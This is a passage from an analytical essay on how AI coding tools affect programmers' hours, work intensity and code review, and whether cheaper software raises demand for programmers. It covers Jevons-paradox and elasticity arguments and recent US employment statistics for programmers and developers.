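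The two findings are compatible if developers check more of the code their own tools generate but less of other people's code. Open-source developers can also drop chores they dislike, while employees usually can't stop reviewing colleagues' work.

In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton looked for a similar shift inside companies, using descriptions of about 17 million Jira tasks from 500 firms. They had a language model label 1 per cent of the tasks, then trained a smaller program on those labels to classify the rest. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the particular company. Changing a page's layout would count, but administration and security work would not.

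Before firms adopted AI, 54 per cent of the average worker's monthly tasks were exposed to it. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point. Exposed tasks are less likely to require decisions or collaboration, so the share should have fallen if engineers had moved up to planning and deciding. Chen and Stratton conclude that the tools "appear to amplify demand for coding output".

But they measured shares of tasks, not hours, and effort can shift from one kind of work to another without changing the mix of tasks. Suppose an engineer works 144 hours a month and completes nine coding tasks and nine others, each taking eight hours. If a tool cuts each coding task to four hours, the engineer can complete 12 of each in the same time. Coding is still half of the tasks, but its share of the hours has fallen from half to a third, and the other tasks now take 96 hours instead of 72.

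Jira also wouldn't show a shift from writing code to supervising agents. The checkout change is one coding task whether the programmer types it or directs an agent, so the kinds of task can stay the same while programmers complete them quite differently. The data cover only interactive tools such as Copilot and Cursor, and Chen and Stratton warn that autonomous agents may have very different effects.

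### Work that nobody would have done

Programmers do some of the new tasks only because AI has made them easier. In the survey of Anthropic's engineers from the previous section, respondents said that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This work included nice-to-have tools, such as interactive dashboards, and experiments that would have taken too much effort by hand. For most kinds of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing a lot more.

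Work that nobody would have done without AI makes claims about hours saved hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer builds a dashboard with Claude in one hour instead of the ten it would have taken by hand. The engineer may report saving nine hours. But if nobody would have built the dashboard by hand, the engineer saved no time and worked an hour more than they would have without Claude.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual, since they use their own company's product at a fast-growing firm. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, and linked their answers to official records. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Most said they spent it on other tasks, and few took more breaks. The records showed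 no measurable change in their pay or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents, so the small saving is weak evidence about programmers now. How people used the time is more informative, because most kept working when they could have taken the hour off.

Developers also spend saved time doing the same task better. In Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), a majority said they were using the saved time to improve code quality.

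### Wider jobs and fewer pauses

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas business school at Berkeley, studied a 200-employee technology company from April to December 2025. The company provided AI tools but didn't require employees to use them. Ye was regularly on site, attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks, and conducted more than 40 interviews.

In an interview with Counts, Ye described three ways work had intensified. People took on tasks that someone else would have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea occurred to them. They also worked on several things at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

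These changes affect the quantities in the first section's equation differently. Sending a prompt over lunch may take 30 seconds, which adds almost nothing to a person's working hours but interrupts the break. Scientific American reports that some employees found their downtime less refreshing. Running several tasks at once raises work intensity even if nobody works longer. When one person's job widens, someone else's hours can grow. Engineers at the company ended up helping colleagues who had used AI to build software and couldn't finish it.

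When Ye asked people about writing prompts and trying things out, they mentioned momentum and new abilities, but when asked about their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye expects this to be self-reinforcing, because colleagues and managers come to expect the extra effort that people first made voluntarily.

Vella and Blincoe found a similar split when they surveyed engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84 per cent said AI had made them more productive. But the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or the feedback they got on their work rose from 14 to 27 per cent. Concentration was the most common complaint. One engineer reported spending less time "in the zone" because waiting for the tool to produce code made them switch tasks more often.

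Ranganathan and Ye's study is good evidence of how work can spread, but weaker evidence of how much it spreads. The study had no similar company without AI for comparison, and growth or a shortage of staff could also have widened people's jobs.

### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of another company emailed its engineering staff with a goal of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The table compares the average developer in the months before the email with the average developer in April 2026.

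| | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 21 | 43 |
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Active weekend days per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

An active day is one on which a developer left some record, such as saving code, opening a pull request or reviewing one. At the old daily rate, one extra active day would have added one or two pull requests a month, but the average developer added 22. The researchers estimate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

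The researchers warn that their measures overstate any increase in hours. The average developer used to leave no record on about seven of the roughly 21 working days in a month, probably because of meetings, planning, holidays or unfinished code. Somebody who now opens twice as many pull requests will leave a record on more of those days without working longer hours. A developer who always stopped work at 7 p.m. but rarely saved code after 4 p.m. would also appear to finish later if they now saved code more often.

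If developers had kept the same habits and only left more records, the share of activity outside their usual hours should have stayed at 7 per cent, but it rose to about 11 per cent. The total number of records also roughly doubled, so a developer who used to leave 100 records a month, seven of them at unusual times, would now leave about 200, with 22 at unusual times. However, the researchers define "usual" by each developer's own habits in 2024, so somebody who has moved from mornings to evenings also counts as working outside usual hours.

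The same reasoning weakens the Multitudes figures from the first section as evidence of longer hours. Code saved outside normal hours rose by less than accepted pull requests did, so if the total amount of code saved rose as fast as pull requests, the share saved outside normal hours fell. Developers may have been busier without working longer days.

Records can also miss work, such as a prompt sent from a phone at lunch or an hour spent reading an agent's plan, that doesn't appear in the project's history. The company's figures therefore suggest that developers' hours rose slightly or stayed about the same, and make a large fall unlikely.

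Managers also did more coding after they started using AI. They opened about 86 per cent more pull requests, while engineers below the top grade opened between 27 and 42 per cent more. The estimate for managers covers only 42 people, many of whom probably wrote little code before. Still, their return to programming suggests that effort does not always move to a higher level.

### Time diaries and reported savings

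Diaries avoid some of the problems with computer records because they can include work that leaves no trace on a computer. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used American diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, particularly after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the lost leisure was time spent socialising rather than screen time. According to Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025), someone who moves to a highly exposed job works 3.5 more hours a week.

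For a 40-hour week, that is an increase of 9 per cent, much larger than anything the company's records suggest for programmers. But exposure describes how well AI suits an occupation, not whether a person uses it. Hours in occupations that suit AI may have risen for other reasons, such as the growth of remote work during the pandemic. The diaries cover many kinds of job and end only a year or so after ChatGPT appeared, before coding agents. They are evidence against the idea that AI was already shortening the working week, but they don't show how agents have affected programmers' hours since.

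In a 2025 survey by Atlassian, the company that makes Jira, 68 per cent of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In its 2026 survey, only about a quarter said it saved at least ten. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) gives the figure as 26 per cent, while *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a report by the Swiss news site Inside IT, gives 25 per cent. Yet 87 per cent of the 2026 respondents agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster.

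The tools probably didn't become less useful in a year when the models improved so much. The results may differ partly because the surveys covered different people. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* covers 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025, whereas the 2026 survey had about 1,100 developers and 400 leaders. The 2025 figure also looks too high. Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, and the Microsoft developers in the previous section spent only about four and a half hours a week coding new features. Atlassian asked about all kinds of work, but to reach ten hours, most developers would still have had to save a lot of time on meetings, documents and searching for information.

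Developers who have used agents for a year may also have stopped comparing a task with how long it would have taken by hand. Or developers may have understood "saved" to mean time they still had left at the end of the week. In that case, developers whose employers had filled that time with new tasks would report a smaller saving, even though each task still took less effort. The survey can't separate these explanations, but all of them are compatible with developers being just as busy as before.

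### Has anybody's week got shorter?

None of these studies records a fall in programmers' hours. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) comes closest, quoting Simon Willison as saying "I am getting more time, but I am exhausted." Willison runs four agents on four different problems and is worn out by about 11 in the morning. He can stop when he is tired because he chooses his own projects and hours, but an employee with the same tools might have to work until five.

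If Willison does stop early, he is working fewer hours because each hour is more intense. A person who can supervise four agents for only three hours a day may get as much done as in eight hours of typing, and feel just as tired.

Shorter days could also be more common than the studies suggest. A salaried programmer who finishes by lunchtime and takes the afternoon off has good reason not to say so in a survey that an employer might see, and could spread the finished changes over the week so that the records look normal. At the company that set a target of doubling output, average output did double, so secret time off can't have been widespread enough to prevent that. Some programmers could still have taken it without this showing in the average, because heavy users of AI opened about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users showed no increase.

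To detect a real fall in working hours, researchers would need diaries from programmers before and after they got agents, and from similar people who didn't get them. The diaries would have to record breaks and simultaneous tasks as well as hours, or they would leave out most of what Ranganathan and Ye saw.

### Why people don't stop

Employers are an obvious reason programmers fill the time saved with more work. Inside IT reports that 60 per cent of developers in Atlassian's survey say their company treats AI use as an indicator of productivity. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, told Scientific American that developers in interviews were "feeling additional pressure to get more work done". Coinbase went further and dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

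But a target alone doesn't seem to raise output much. At the company that wanted to double its output, the number of pull requests barely changed when it announced the goal. Each developer's number rose when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The developers who felt the most pressure may have adopted AI first, so the target could have mattered more than the timing suggests. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, work spread even though employees didn't have to use AI.

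Competition can keep hours long even where no manager sets a target. Suppose an hour of a programmer's work earns a firm $100 and costs it $80. If a tool raises the earnings to $160, the profit on each extra hour rises from $20 to $80, so the firm has more reason to want longer hours, provided it can sell the extra output. If rivals do the same and cut prices, much of the gain passes to customers, but a firm that shortens its week may lose business. Jiang and colleagues find that the link between AI and longer hours is stronger in competitive markets, where workers have less bargaining power. They also find the link where AI makes it easier for employers to monitor people.

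Many programmers enjoy the work, too. Willison has talked to people who are losing sleep because they can't resist building another feature with "just one more prompt". Choosing to spend an hour this way at midnight is closer to a hobby than to overtime, although the employer may still get the feature and the programmer loses just as much sleep.

If novelty were the main reason, people should return to their old habits once they got used to the tools. Developers at the company with the target hadn't done so by April 2026, although some had been using AI for a year. The researchers estimate that the time between a developer's first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes when the developer adopted AI, and by a little over an hour at the level of use in April 2026. More of the day's activity also fell outside usual hours. But new models and agents arrived throughout that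 period, so the novelty had little chance to wear off.

Correcting AI output also takes time. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 65 per cent of developers said extra work reviewing AI-generated code caused delays, compared with 51 per cent for searching for information and 50 per cent for meetings. Inside IT reports that 72 per cent found more friction in their work than before AI, while InfoQ reports that only 28 per cent found noticeably less. These two figures add up to 100, so the 72 per cent may include people who noticed no difference.

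The novelty of the tools should fade, and correcting their output should take less time as models improve. Pressure from employers and competitors has no similar reason to ease. Of these causes, competition best explains why hours would stay long even after the tools become reliable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from diaries of people in other jobs.

### New features or repairs?

The saved time can go to new features or to repairing what the tools broke. At the company with the target, the researchers sorted pull requests by their titles. They estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied the number of bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and new features by 2.1, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. But developers had started with twice as many features as fixes, so the average developer produced about six more features a month and between four and five more fixes.

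A fix may repair an old fault that nobody had time for, which is useful new work, or a fault that an AI agent recently introduced. To tell these apart, the researchers checked how often developers opened a fix in the same project within seven days of merging a change. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so most of the difference seems to come from AI users being busier in general.

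That comparison covers only repairs by the person who wrote the change. In open-source projects, Vella and Blincoe cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code after Copilot arrived but wrote 19 per cent less original code. Less experienced contributors produced more code, and the most experienced developers seem to have spent their time checking it. Something similar may happen in companies, where engineering leaders told Atlassian they spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

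The company with the target left much of this extra checking to software. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. The number that reviewers approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

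So the time that AI freed from coding did not all go into checking, and some checking was no longer done. The company still didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but code that works today can be hard to change later. In April 2025, 19 per cent of the engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study named maintainability as their main concern about AI code, up from 3 per cent six months earlier. If they are right, companies that saved hours on careful review will later spend some of those hours on repairs.

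### Who gets the benefit?

An employee who produces twice as much in the same hours for the same salary gains neither money nor leisure. The employer may gain if the extra work is worth something. Chen and Stratton put the growth in finished tasks at no more than 12 per cent, which suggests that many firms had less gain to share than the coding figures imply.

Some of the gain goes to AI companies. At the company with the target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by about 70 per cent over the same period, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold. The spending per developer is still much less than a programmer's salary, and the researchers don't know how much the extra pull requests earned.

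Customers benefit when competition forces firms to pass on lower costs. Jiang and colleagues argue that when workers have little bargaining power, consumers or firms often get the gains from AI. In the Danish records, people who saved time with chatbots got no measurable increase in pay, which is consistent with this argument.

Workers can still benefit in ways that pay and hours don't measure. Many of the engineers Vella and Blincoe studied used AI to attempt work in unfamiliar languages or to avoid tedious tasks. Someone who works the same 40 hours but spends fewer of them copying standard code may have a better job, even if it is more tiring.

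The programmer Steve Yegge uses the term "AI vampire" for the problem of who keeps the saved hours. Srinivasa Desikan argues that the benefits depend on a person's position. A senior engineer such as Willison can decide what to do with the saved hours, whereas a junior one usually works on what a manager assigns. One junior engineer in San Francisco described being "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on the manager's instructions to the tool. Chen and Stratton add that if firms fill the saved time with more coding tasks, junior engineers get fewer chances to show the judgement and collaboration that would earn them a promotion.

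## When does cheaper software raise the demand for programmers?

When competition forces firms to pass on what they save with AI, software gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. Programmers gain work only if the extra software takes more hours to make than the tools have saved. Many people in the debate expect this and call it the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian argument about coal.

### Coal and iron

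In *The Coal Question*, the economist William Stanley Jevons (1865) thought that better engines and furnaces would exhaust Britain's coal sooner. People who worried about running out were often told that these improvements would make the coal last, but Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it.

Jevons's main example is the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable. Investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more, until the furnaces together burn more coal than before. In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third, but their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have made more than 30 times as much iron. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since Britain was building railways.

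Jevons left household coal out of his argument. Domestic fires burned about a third of the total, and he thought people could reduce this by accepting less comfort. A family wants only so much heat, so a more efficient grate might have permanently reduced the coal it burned.

The Jevons paradox is about total use of the resource being saved, which in ironmaking is coal. AI coding tools save programmers' hours, and software is the product, like iron. A boom in software therefore doesn't show that the paradox applies, because total hours can fall while output grows. People often confuse the resource with the product. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who expect more developers, but in the message Schmidt quotes, "Jevons paradox strikes again!", Nadella predicts only that people will use more AI.

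Jevons applied the idea to labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more jobs. He believed that seamstresses earned more because of the sewing machine, though he gave no figures.

### The condition for more work

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) works out when cheaper software raises the demand for programmers. Suppose programmers' pay is the only cost of software, and let *A* be the amount each programmer produces. If *A* doubles, each feature takes half the labour, and competition halves its price. Customers then buy more. The labour needed is the quantity they buy divided by *A*, so it rises only if they buy more than twice as much.

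How much more they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *e* stays the same at every price, the quantity grows in proportion to *A* to the power *e*. Measured against the position before the tool:

labour needed = *A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

The table shows what happens when productivity doubles.

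| Elasticity | Price | Software bought | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 283% | 141% |

In the first section's example, a tool cut the effort per feature by three quarters, so *A* is 4. If the price fell in proportion, the elasticity of demand was 0.5 for the shop that doubled its output and needed half the hours. It was about 1.2 for the shop whose output rose to 5.4 times its earlier level.

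*A* measures finished software, which has grown much less than code. Chen and Stratton's estimates allow for at most 12 per cent more finished tasks at firms with agents. With a 12 per cent gain, the labour needed would fall by about 5 per cent if the elasticity were 0.5 and rise by about 6 per cent if it were 1.5. Cheaper production can't change employment much in either direction until the gains in finished software are much larger.

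The formula may also overestimate the fall in price. Suppose programmers' pay is half the price of a product, and the rest covers sales, servers and profit. Doubling their productivity then cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 54 per cent more software, but programmers' total hours fall by 23 per cent. For software that a firm writes for itself, labour is usually a larger part of the cost, so the formula fits better.

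### Cloth, steel and cars

American textile mills, steelworks and car factories added workers for decades while machines reduced the labour needed to make each yard of cloth, ton of steel or car. During the nineteenth century, productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed about three times as much labour.

Later, the same kind of progress eliminated jobs. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports took some of these jobs, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand. He estimates that the elasticity of demand had fallen almost to zero:

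| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many new uses affordable. Once people have full wardrobes and curtains in every room, another price cut adds little to sales. At cotton's 1995 elasticity, doubling productivity would nearly halve the amount of work.

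Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His model fits the three industries closely, but he fitted it to their whole histories, so a mill owner in 1900 could not have used it to predict when demand would become saturated. While demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster, but it also brings saturation sooner. Partly for that reason, he limited his conclusions about AI to the next ten or twenty years.

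### Where is software on this path?

Bessen thinks software is still at an early stage, when higher productivity creates jobs. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that software output per American developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, after adjusting for prices. That is about 4 per cent a year, but total output grew by about 9 per cent a year, so firms needed more developers. Given this record, he finds it hard to see why a further 50 per cent gain from AI would not create jobs too.

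If falling prices caused all the growth in output, the elasticity would be a little over 2, about the same as cotton's in 1810. But smartphones, the web and a larger economy would have increased demand even at constant prices. If they accounted for six of the nine percentage points, falling prices would explain only about three, and the elasticity would be about 0.8. Better tools would then have slightly reduced the number of jobs, while the profession grew for other reasons. Bessen's totals fit both explanations, just as either better languages or cheaper computers could explain the earlier growth in IT jobs.

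So we can't infer the price elasticity of demand for software from the growth of the profession. Narayanan and Kapoor call software "highly 'price elastic'", but they also rely on the growth in software and jobs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether demand will grow proportionally more than costs fall.

There may be no single answer, because software is several markets. Griffith, in *Eight Software Markets That AI Will Transform Differently*, asks what limits production in each. AI helps a lot where the limit is the skill to write code. It helps less where the limit is knowledge of the customer's field, and it might not help at all where the limit is a regulator's approval. For example, a hospital that waits a year for approval of each new system won't double its orders because the code costs half as much.

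Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come closer to isolating the effect of a tool. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to manage their code. Each firm reviewed its contract on a regular date, set before GitHub sold Copilot to companies, and firms were more likely to adopt Copilot once that date arrived. Because the dates were unrelated to how fast a firm was growing, the researchers could compare firms with early and late reviews. Among firms that adopted because of a review, Copilot had reduced quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 per cent after one year, but the total number employed had not measurably changed.

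The result combines the hours Copilot saved with any extra software the firms decided to make, so the extra software did not make up for the saving in that first year. But Jevons's mechanism also depends on new furnaces, and a study of established firms leaves out jobs at companies founded because software became cheap. The study also covers only Copilot, and only up to mid-2025.

### How much software is waiting to be written?

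People who expect more jobs usually point to software that nobody has built because it cost too much. Osmani's example is a dashboard that would make one team 10 per cent more efficient but take a week to build. Jevons's book has a similar example in Thomas Savery's early steam engine. It wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high".

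Willison wrote in 2024 that demand for custom software had exceeded supply almost since computers were invented. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software with food. When farming became more productive, people could eat only a little more, so most farm jobs disappeared. They see no such limit on the demand for software, and note that a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code.

A long list of unbuilt tools shows that people would buy more software if it were cheaper, but it doesn't show that they would buy enough to replace the programming hours that AI saves. People also have limited time to use software. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in their total use.

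Some of the people making this argument would profit if it were true. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, said in May 2026 that AI "multiplies demand for software", in the same post that announced job cuts. Willison shares the hope, but points out that GitLab depends on a growing number of paying developers and that its share price had halved in a year. Aaron Levie, whose version of the argument prompted Osmani's essay, runs the business software company Box. HackerRank, which Schmidt cites as another optimist, sells programming tests that employers use in hiring. Predicting fewer developers can also be profitable, because AI companies can charge more for their tools if customers expect to save on salaries. Schmidt, who makes that prediction, sells coaching to executives who manage developers.

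**Are firms short of ideas?** Schmidt argues that many companies lack good ideas for software, so more developers wouldn't help them. His evidence is mostly personal, including a freelancer who now runs six projects at once. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, gives a more specific example of a manufacturer with 50 employees that has no custom software because nobody there can specify what it should do or manage the project. Cheaper code doesn't solve either problem.

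Cheaper code might lead a manufacturer that has no developers to hire one. Suppose a developer costs $120,000 a year and could make software worth $80,000 to the firm in that time, so the firm hires nobody. If AI doubles what the developer can make, and the extra software is worth as much as the original, the total is worth $160,000 and the firm has a reason to hire. The developer would spend much of their time finding out what the factory needs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers already work for firms outside the software industry, and they think the share might grow.

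People who never hired a developer may also build some of the new software themselves. In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake describes a small program that an agent writes in seven minutes and somebody runs once and forgets. The same job would have taken two hours by hand. With only one user, the program needs no sales staff and little documentation. He expects an explosion in software engineering, but not in jobs for the people who now build similar applications at one company after another.

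He expected specialists to keep the hardest work, partly because Claude failed most of the tests when he asked it to translate a database program into another language over Christmas 2025. Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun has since weakened that example, although an expert still supervised the work.

Some evidence suggests that customers have started to build software instead of buying it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Nobody measured how much spending this replaced. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 18.6 per cent of those who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid supplier. Most were making small scripts or tools for their own team.

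American investment figures suggest that firms are not replacing packaged software with their own. Packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent of software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms made for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. However, statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figures would miss a tool that an accountant made with an AI agent.

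If customers do switch, total work could rise while programmers lose jobs. Suppose a supplier employs 50 people to make a product for 1,000 firms. If each firm instead had one employee spend a tenth of their time building and maintaining its own version, the work would equal that of 100 full-time employees, none of them programmers. Brooks described the reverse in the 1980s, when firms replaced custom programs with shared packages.

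Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen on a large scale. They argue that the hard part is making good decisions and being accountable for the result, and that people made the same prediction about FORTRAN and COBOL. They write that "It never happened," but this overlooks the spreadsheet. Their argument is stronger for software that can do damage. They cite a study of open-source developers in which code that people accepted from agents without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone.

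### When AI does the task itself

Bessen's formula treats AI as a tool that makes programmers more productive, so the cost of a feature falls as fast as the hours in it. When AI takes over a task, the firm also has to pay for the AI. Let *h* be the human hours in each feature and *c* its total cost, both as a share of what they were before. Then:

labour needed = *h* × *c*^(−*e*)

If the AI is free, *c* equals *h* and the result is the same as before. If it isn't, the cost falls by less than the hours do, and an elasticity of 1 is no longer enough to protect jobs. The checkout change now takes two hours instead of eight, so *h* is 0.25. Suppose the AI company charges the equivalent of 1.2 hours of the programmer's pay. The total cost is then 3.2 hours' pay, so *c* is 0.4. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy 2.5 times as much, and the labour needed falls to 62.5 per cent of its old level.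 The elasticity would have to be about 1.5 to keep the labour needed unchanged.

At most firms, AI still costs far less than programmers, so the difference is small. But at Spawn the AI bill is 30 times the payroll, so halving the programmers' hours would cut the combined cost by less than 2 per cent. Customers would hardly notice a saving that small, so higher sales would bring back almost none of the lost work.

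Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. In their model, automation always reduces workers' share of income, and it can reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity. In the checkout example, pay falls from 100 per cent of the cost of the change to 62.5 per cent.

The size of the effect depends on how much of a job AI can take over. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models occupations in which AI carries out tasks and people judge the results. If the human work of carrying out tasks falls by 10 per cent, total labour per unit of output falls by 7.5 per cent in one occupation and by 5.7 per cent in another, where judging is a larger part of the job. The Microsoft developers spent 11 per cent of their week coding new features, so a 10 per cent fall in that coding would save only about 1 per cent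 of their week.

Cheaper software therefore creates more programming jobs only if demand is elastic and, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, programmers are also hard to replace. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of substitution of 0.25 suggests that they are, but that figure is based on autocomplete. An agent that also tests and reviews code can replace some of the effort that used to be scarce.

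In the extreme case, AI does everything, *h* is zero, and there is no work for programmers, however much demand for software grows. Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation.

People can also gain new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the demand for labour. In 2022, very few people had the job of deciding which customer records an AI agent may read, or working out how an attacker might trick it. Repairing an agent's mistakes also employs people, but it makes software more expensive, so lower sales offset some of the added demand for labour. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to the American economy, they found that over the previous three decades machines had taken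 over tasks faster than before, while new tasks had made up for less of the loss.

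## Are there fewer programming jobs since AI coding tools arrived?

More Americans make software for a living than in June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot. But firms advertise far fewer software jobs than before the pandemic, and young people find it harder to get one. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to either problem. Data from the largest official survey end in May 2025, when autonomous agents had only just appeared.

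### Output, productivity and jobs

Bessen counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their productivity also seems to have grown faster. Output per developer rose 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster still, by about 9.3 per cent a year.

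Since output is the number of developers multiplied by output per developer, any two of these growth rates determine the third:

1 + growth in jobs = (1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in output per developer)

If output grows by 9.3 per cent a year, jobs grow by 5.2 per cent a year at the old rate of productivity growth and by 3.1 per cent at the new one. Starting from about 2.1 million developers in 2022, the difference is roughly 140,000 jobs after three years. AI could therefore have left that many fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been, even as the total kept rising, unless it also made output grow faster.

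Bessen doesn't say which years the 9.3 per cent covers, and the figure fits the whole period since 2003 better than the last few years. An increase from 2.1 to 2.5 million in just over three years is about 5.5 per cent a year. If productivity also grew by 6.0 per cent a year, output must have grown by nearly 12 per cent a year. Either demand for software accelerated after 2022, as people who cite the Jevons paradox would expect, or the February count is too high. Counts for a single month are often unreliable, and the government's household survey gives an average of only 2.25 million for 2025.

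The faster productivity growth is also uncertain. Bessen calls three years of data "only suggestive". Many firms hired more developers in 2022 than they could use, so output per developer may have been unusually low that year and then recovered without AI. The figures also measure output per person, not per hour, so longer working days would look like higher productivity.

### Programmers and developers

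American statistics still count programmers, who turn other people's designs into code, separately from developers. Writing code is not developers' main responsibility, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. If AI moves work to a higher level, there should be fewer programmers and more developers over time.

The table combines the survey of employers with the household survey. The latest employer results are for May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The household results are from the Bureau's *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

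| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, employer survey | 132,740 | – | 92,230 |
| Developers, employer survey | 1,534,790 | – | 1,687,890 |
| Programmers, household survey | – | 334,000 | 381,000 |
| Developers, household survey | – | 2,077,000 | 2,254,000 |
| Full-time programmers, household survey | 422,000 | 325,000 | 352,000 |

In the employer survey, the number of programmers fell by 31 per cent in three years and the number of developers rose by 10 per cent, as expected. But in the household survey, both numbers rose between 2024 and 2025, and the number of programmers rose by a larger percentage. The comparison between those two years is imprecise because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data in October 2025.

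It is also unclear whether AI has sped up the long decline in the number of programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series for full-time programmers fell by an average of 2.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2021, and by 2.3 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025. Starting the comparison in 2022 gives a fall of 5.9 per cent a year, because the number jumped by 35,000 that year. In the employer survey, however, the decline accelerated from about 6 per cent a year before 2022 to 11 per cent a year since.

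Some of these programmers probably do the same work under a new title. For 2025, the household survey counts four times as many programmers as the employer survey. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but they make up only about 6 per cent of programmers, so most of the gap must have other causes. One is probably that people call themselves programmers when their employers list them as something else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Computer Programmers* that programmers' and developers' jobs overlap at some firms. The Bureau also expects developers to take over some of the more skilled programming tasks while AI automates repetitive ones.

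Relabelling can't explain the overall growth, however. Even if all 40,510 programming jobs that disappeared from the employer survey were simply renamed as developer jobs, they would make up only about a quarter of the 153,100 developer jobs that firms added. The two occupations together grew by 6.8 per cent. The figures are therefore good evidence that employment rose. They are weak evidence that the work moved to a higher level, because relabelling could account for the whole fall in programmers.

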